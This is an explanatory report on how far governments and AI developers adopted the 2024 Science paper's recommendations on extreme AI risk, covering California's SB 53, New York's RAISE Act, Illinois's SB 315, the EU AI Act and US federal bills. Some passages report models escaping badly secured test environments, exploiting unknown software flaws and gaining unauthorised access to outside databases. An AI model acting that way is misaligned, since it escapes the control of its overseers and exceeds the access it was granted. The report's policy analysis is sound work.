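# Adoption of scientists' AI risk recommendations by governments and developers, 2023–2026

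## What the scientists recommended and how adoption is judged

In May 2024, twenty-five researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*, setting out what governments and AI companies should do about the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They observed that companies were turning to generalist systems, which can act and pursue goals on their own, and argued that such systems could cause large-scale social harm, serve malicious users or irreversibly escape human control. Researchers had warned of this before without agreeing on a remedy. In this paper they proposed one, and most of their recommendations are specific enough to check, two and a half years later, whether anyone has carried them out.

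Three of the authors hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. The others include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper came out.

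*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared with twenty-four authors, and Trevor Darrell joined them for the version in *Science*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), in a notice with the same title, dates the first version to 24 October 2023, eight days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The *Science* version went online on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul. One co-author, commenting online on the first version, liked that it had "no participation from industry" and that it was the first joint expert statement on what to do other than pause AI development. The first point needs some qualification, because the final version's declaration of interests lists Shai Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems,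 and Hadfield as a policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023.

### The eleven requests

Most of the requests concern frontier AI, meaning the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The scientists describe these as systems that developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers and that have the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities. The definition is relative, so a model leaves the frontier once stronger ones overtake it, even though its abilities have not changed. The scientists wanted no undue bureaucracy for small, predictable models or low-risk academic research.

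Kept close to the *Science* text, the requests of Bengio and colleagues are these:

1. Governments should build national institutions with "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly", and fund them far beyond almost any plan of the time.
2. Regulators should mandate protection for whistleblowers.
3. Regulators should mandate incident reporting.
4. Regulators should make developers register key information about frontier systems and their data sets, throughout the life of each system.
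5. Regulators should monitor model development and the use of supercomputers.
6. Regulators should require developers to admit outside auditors from the start of a model's development. The auditors should have on-site access, white-box access (to the model's internals, not only to its answers) and permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what it can be made to do.
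7. Developers should carry the burden of proof and present safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.
8. Regulators should hold developers and owners of frontier AI legally accountable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented".
9. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be prepared to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, halt development and deployment, mandate access controls and require security "robust to state-level hackers".
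10. Until regulation is complete, major AI companies should lay out if-then commitments: stated safety measures that they will take if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. The commitments should be detailed, and independent parties should scrutinise them.
11. Major technology companies and public funders should give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

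Two figures show roughly how far practice in 2024 was from these requests. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, gives the US AI Safety Institute's budget as $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. It also gives an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Although this figure measures publications rather than budgets, it shows that safety research was still far from a one-third share.

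Several of the requests had been milder seven months earlier, in October 2023. The authors then wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems "before deployment", but did not specify how deep that access should go. They asked for models to be registered but did not mention data sets. They wanted expert institutions without commenting on their funding, and did not mention safety cases in the main text. The one-third share and the if-then commitments were almost the same in both versions.

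In the meantime, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the countries at Bletchley Park had issued a joint declaration, and the European Union had settled the text of its AI Act. The authors cited all three as first steps that fell well short of what was needed. Philip Torr of Oxford, one of the twenty-five authors, said it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

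### Requirements that tighten with capability

The scientists' largest addition in 2024 was a call for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", an idea that connects their other recommendations. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed.

A legislature could require in advance that any model able to break into well-defended computer networks unaided be protected by security that could stop a foreign intelligence service. The rule would cost companies almost nothing until a model had that ability. The duty would then apply to its developer at once, without anyone having to draft and pass a new bill.

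Much of the design's appeal is political, because a legislator who expects superhuman AI within three years and one who never expects it can vote for the same rule. They disagree only about whether it will ever apply. The design also addresses delay. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI "decades could be too long".

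The weak point of these triggers is measurement, because they work only if somebody notices in time that a model has reached the milestone. The same authors had written in 2023 that some capabilities come to light only during training "or even well after deployment", so a rule that waits for a positive test may take effect too late. Auditors who are present from the start of development have a better chance of catching a capability early. A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is acceptably safe, even if nobody has proved it dangerous. The authors also left much of the design to others. They named kinds of dangerous capability, such as self-replication and help with pandemic pathogens, but didn't specify a test result at which a duty should begin.

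Several lawmakers have since chosen a quantity that is easier to establish, which is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work this out before training starts, which nobody can do for the ability to hack a network. But compute is only a stand-in for capability. Better algorithms and added tools can make a model more dangerous with little extra training, and a fixed number in a statute does not move when they do. A law with a compute threshold can satisfy many of the eleven requests and still lack the automatic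 tightening that the authors considered central.

### Related statements

Scientists have kept issuing statements, many of them signed by Bengio or Hinton, and some contain requests that the 2024 paper lacks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a consensus statement in Venice in September 2024. Emergency preparedness was one of its three proposals, IT-Online reported. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, described in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, has more than 200 signatories, who want international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. It adds a deadline, the end of 2026, and the prospect of a binding treaty. Bengio and Russell also signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration of 27 March 2026 by former heads of government,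 Nobel laureates and AI researchers. It covers military use, mass surveillance and the electricity and water that data centres consume, and it gives the United Nations an essential role, but it contains few measures precise enough to score.

Two statements from autumn 2026 are more concrete. In September, 22 researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among the authors, who wrote in a personal capacity. Independence from industry, which had pleased a co-author in 2023, was no longer the aim. According to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), the researchers want companies to report how far they have automated their research, and they want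 a mechanism for slowing or pausing development when a company misses safety standards. They also want regulators to station supervisors inside the companies, which goes further than the auditors proposed in 2024.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on models that can carry out cyberattacks. They asked developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI.

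Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. The report does not belong on the list because it endorses no particular policy for a government to adopt.

### How the scores work

There is a precedent for scoring of this kind. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared rival proposals for AI rules in a table, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023). It had columns for registration, third-party audits, burden of proof and liability, and a separate one for safety measures that nobody could enforce. That separation is worth keeping, because a strong promise and a weak law fail in different ways. Each measure therefore gets two marks. The adoption score describes its legal standing on 6 December 2026:

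| Adoption score | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Binding and in force | A law or regulation imposes the duty, and the duty has begun |
| Voluntary | Developers or governments act on a promise or agreement and can stop without legal penalty |
| Pending | A bill is before a legislature, or a law has passed but its duty has not begun |
| Reversed | A measure took effect and a later decision withdrew or displaced it |
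| Not attempted | No law, promise or live bill exists |

A bill that died before taking effect leaves a jurisdiction marked "not attempted", which understates the legislators' efforts. "Reversed" includes preemption, where federal law displaces a state law already in effect. A jurisdiction can have two marks at once, such as when its legislature is debating a replacement for a rule that the executive has withdrawn.

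The second mark, the match, describes how closely a measure fits the wording of the request. A full match contains every element of the request. A partial match contains some of the important elements but lacks others. A nominal match shares the subject or label and little else. Legal force does not affect the match because the adoption score already covers it.

How good a score is depends on what the scientists asked for. They asked companies to make if-then commitments as a bridge until regulation arrived, so a score of "voluntary" with a full match meets that request completely. On licensing and halting, they asked governments to be prepared, so a legal power would satisfy them even if no minister had used it yet.

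Suppose a developer agrees to let a government safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, try out a new model a few weeks before release, but the institute's staff can only put questions to the nearly finished model. The sixth request has three elements besides compulsion: the examiners come from outside the company, they have on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access, and they start when development starts. Only the first element is present, so the match is partial, and the adoption score is "voluntary".

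The two marks can change independently. If the developer gave the institute access to the model's internals from the first day of training, the match would become full, but the score would stay at voluntary. If a statute required developers to send a regulator their own summary of their own tests, the score would be binding and the match nominal. An observer who looked only at legal force would rank the statute higher, although outsiders would learn far more about the model from the voluntary agreement.

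Events in 2026 showed that voluntary agreements can lack enforcement and be quickly reversed. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that, as Reuters noted, had no formal enforcement mechanism. The Trump administration had meanwhile blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October. The British arrangement would have scored "reversed" on 10 October and "voluntary" again by 12 October, with no change in British law.

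### Adoption and causation

Even if a measure fully matched a recommendation and was binding, that would not prove that the scientists brought it about, because others had already asked for much the same. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations from the spring of 2023, reproduced in the forum post *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, include third-party audits, national AI agencies, liability for harm caused by AI and more money for safety research. Hadfield herself, with two other writers, had called for a national registry of large models before the first version of the paper appeared. A government that set up such a registry in 2025 could have taken the idea from any of these sources or from its own officials.

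Timing can also mislead, because a policy that follows a recommendation may have other causes. Biden signed his executive order six days after the paper's first version came out, far too soon for the paper to have shaped a document that officials had spent months drafting. Scientists and legislators can also respond to the same event. The October 2026 letter followed a series of incidents in which models had escaped badly secured test environments, and any later law may result more from those incidents than from the letter.

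Adoption is judged by comparing texts and dates. Showing that the scientists caused it requires evidence, such as drafting records and officials' testimony, that a government or company would have acted later, more weakly or not at all if the scientists had said nothing. The 2024 paper's 232 citations in the Scopus database don't show this, because they reflect attention from other researchers. A poor adoption score also doesn't show that the scientists had no effect, because a recommendation can shape a bill that later fails.

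## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Most of the scientists' requests that have become binding did so through four laws. Three are American state laws that share much of their wording, and the fourth is the chapter of the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models. On 6 December 2026, the Californian and European duties were in force, and those in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

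| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 21 May 2024 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ for the heavier duties |
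| Annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No test |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

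The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the European compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The model in the earlier calculation, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be subject to the heavier European duties but to none of the three state laws. The maximum penalties differ even more. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $300 million in the European Union and $1 million per violation in California.

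### California's "trust but verify" law

The California Senate passed SB 53 in a final vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 does not include the mandatory third-party audits or the "kill switch" for certain systems that appeared in earlier Californian proposals (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

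SB 53's design is known as "trust but verify" and comes from a report on frontier AI that a working group wrote for Newsom. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), an implementation study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the design as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Regulating early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their safety methods and requires them to publish their choices. The state can then check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better rules later.

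The centre of the scheme is the safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out its if-then commitments and risk procedures. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large frontier developer must:

- write and publish a safety framework, and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
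- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office;
- give employees who report dangers a confidential channel and protection from retaliation;
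- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

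The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose a company's framework promises to release a model that can conduct cyberattacks on its own only after outside testers have tried to misuse it. If the company skips this testing, the Attorney General can sue it for breaking its framework. A competitor that never made the promise could legally release the same model untested, as long as it described its practice truthfully. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep frameworks vague, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

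The statute provides for less verification than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. State officials receive summaries and incident reports, employees can raise concerns with them, and the Attorney General can sue. But the statute does not empower any official to test a model, approve a framework or inspect a laboratory. Its penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

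Official evidence from the first year is scarce, largely because the law doesn't require annual government reports until 2027. Starting on 1 January of that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on incidents, and the Attorney General on employee disclosures. Until then, the public must rely mainly on what the companies publish, because incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its visible conduct, but they can't see whether its confidential submissions are complete.

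In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered some basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They also wanted California to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They note that models had by then exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion would not necessarily count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage.

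Their study is well informed but not entirely detached. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with twenty-four others, sat on the study's advisory group. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a second adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53's most visible effect so far has been on other legislatures. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill with a different structure. Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that it passed the state Senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad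 obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53.

The most important provision removed from the original text, which Counsel Stack preserves, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A requirement to keep records of safety tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them was also removed. As a result, none of the three state laws directly forbids the release of a dangerous model, whatever the developer's own tests have shown, and the only restraint is the developer's framework.

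New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million; it was originally $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026). The maximum for repeat violations is now $3 million, down from the $30 million reported in TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original definition covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could have met that definition but now fall below the revenue threshold.

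New York added some administrative capacity that California lacks. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will carry out the law, and large developers will pay for the office. They must file a disclosure statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, a phrase missing from California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets the office impose additional reporting and publication duties by regulation, so New York can demand more information without passing another law if the first frameworks are uninformative.

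Illinois's SB 315 follows the Californian model but adds the independent audit that California had dropped. The state Senate replaced the bill's entire original text before passing it on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

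The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

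The audit covers compliance with the framework and the law's publication duties, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report. The statute does not mention testing the model itself. Even so, it requires someone outside the company to examine more than the company's published summaries, and SB 53 does not.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A regulated company's support may show that the rules are workable, but it may also show that they require little that is new. The California legislature's findings give some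 evidence for the second explanation, because they acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made following such frameworks a legal duty, including for large developers that had not adopted one.

### The European Union's AI Act

The Council of the European Union gave final approval to the AI Act the day after the 2024 paper went online in *Science*. The text had been settled for months, so the paper could not have influenced it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

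The duties come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union, must also:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
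- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second tier is a compromise. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model, a broad model on which other products are built, to reduce foreseeable risks and register the model in an EU database. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The final Act keeps binding duties, but applies the risk-related ones only to the most capable models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice.

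Independent experts drafted that code, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, commits developers to a safety framework, as the state laws do. It also commits them to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model before release and, in many cases, to have independent evaluators assess the model. The AI Office therefore receives much more than the public summaries California relies on.

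Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

For the first year, the AI Office relied on cooperation and said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine providers from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to other parts of the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but did not propose changing that date. Four months is a short time to build a case, because the Commission must gather evidence and hear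 the company before imposing a fine.

### Whether the duties tighten with capability

The state laws only indirectly provide the automatic tightening that the scientists wanted. Once a model crosses 10²⁶ operations, the same statutory duties apply whether it can write competent software or disable a power grid. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller or less advanced models might become dangerous and concluded that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", whereas automatic triggers are meant to avoid the wait for new legislation.

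The safety frameworks come closer to what the scientists recommended. A large developer must define capability thresholds, attach safeguards to them and comply with its own framework. When a model reaches a threshold, a stricter duty applies immediately, and the Attorney General can enforce it. But the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides on the safeguard. It can also weaken the framework shortly before a release if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

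European law relies less on a fixed compute threshold. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", comparable to those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can designate a model that used less compute, and can adjust the threshold without new legislation. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also grows with the danger, because safeguards that were adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor. The developer and the AI Office must still judge which safeguards are adequate, because the law does not tie specific measures to specific test results.

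This report rates the laws in California and the European Union "binding and in force" on this recommendation, and those in New York and Illinois "pending". All four partly match the recommendation, and the European rules come closest. None would relax automatically if AI progress slowed.

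## The reversal of 2025 and the federal bills of 2026

No federal statute imposes duties on frontier developers comparable to those in the three state laws, although the federal government acted before any of the states. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold all three state laws now use. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on testing, required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and started a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power.

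President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he told agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend or withdraw it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

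The repeal ended the reporting duty, which was the order's main compulsory duty on developers, but left much of the rest in place. Most of what survived was advice or internal administration. The government's safety institute continued under a new name, the testing guidance stayed available, the computing pilot went on, and an April 2025 White House memorandum kept the chief AI officers.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. A finished regulation is harder to undo because the agency must normally publish a proposal to repeal it, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation on reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it had not passed one.

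Three weeks after the repeal, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. The statement was not binding and contained few safety commitments, so neither refusal changed any developer's duties.

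### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed.

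Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group partly funded by donors concerned about AI safety, was prominent on the states' side.

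On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Displacing a state law takes a federal statute, a regulation based on one, or a court ruling, so the order relied on pressure. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding. It also called for a legislative proposal on preemption.

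The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which does not deal with catastrophic risk. The frontier laws have so far survived, and California's has been in force all year. One argument the order suggested, that state rules unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The order also did little to deter legislators. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following summer.

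### The Great American AI Act

Preemption therefore depended on Congress. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

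In exchange, the draft offered a federal counterpart to SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would publish safety frameworks. Developers would report critical incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. Twice a year, a federally licensed private verification organisation would check each large developer's compliance and judge whether its framework was adequate. Judging adequacy goes beyond the Illinois law, which requires auditors to check only whether a company follows its framework.

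The safety institute's new powers and the preemption clause would both have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew the system or leave regulation to the states again.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

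### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925), which is devoted to frontier AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers of developer, each also subject to the duties of the tiers below it.

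| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual compliance auditor; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
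| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The spending test would cover some developers that New York left out when it replaced its own spending test with one based on revenue. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue over three years and $3 billion in development costs would count as large under H.R. 9925, but would fall below the state laws' revenue threshold. If it spent the same amount but sold nothing, it would owe only the lowest tier's duties.

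H.R. 9925 would also have had the federal government set the minimum content of safety frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to write those requirements. SB 53, by contrast, lists the subjects a framework must cover and lets each company decide what to say about them.

The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

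0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

so on a simple weighing of expected values the model passes easily. A rule that capped the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would stop the same model. The bill has no such cap, and the more useful a model is, the more danger its definition can accommodate.

Each developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring applicants for a verifier's licence to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

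A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of up to 90 days on a full one. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million a day for breaches of an emergency order. An ordinary violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

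The bill departs from the 2024 paper in two ways. Bengio and his co-authors wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, but the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at any hearing on it. They also wanted requirements to tighten as capabilities grew, but the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. If better algorithms allowed a company to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

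### The Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan's bill did not reach a vote. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a September committee session to amend the bill. He wanted new rules on containing models during testing, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

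Meanwhile, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a Senate bill. It centered on a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and that the bill would override state laws.

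A duty of care would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets a company limit its obligations by promising little in its framework. The duty's strength would depend on the meaning of "reasonable steps". If officials and courts judged this by the industry's usual practice, the duty would mostly restrain companies that did less than their competitors. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so these terms were open for discussion and not yet agreed.

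John Kennedy, a Republican senator, thought a full AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them, when the outgoing Congress still sits. He sought unanimous consent for a much smaller measure requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

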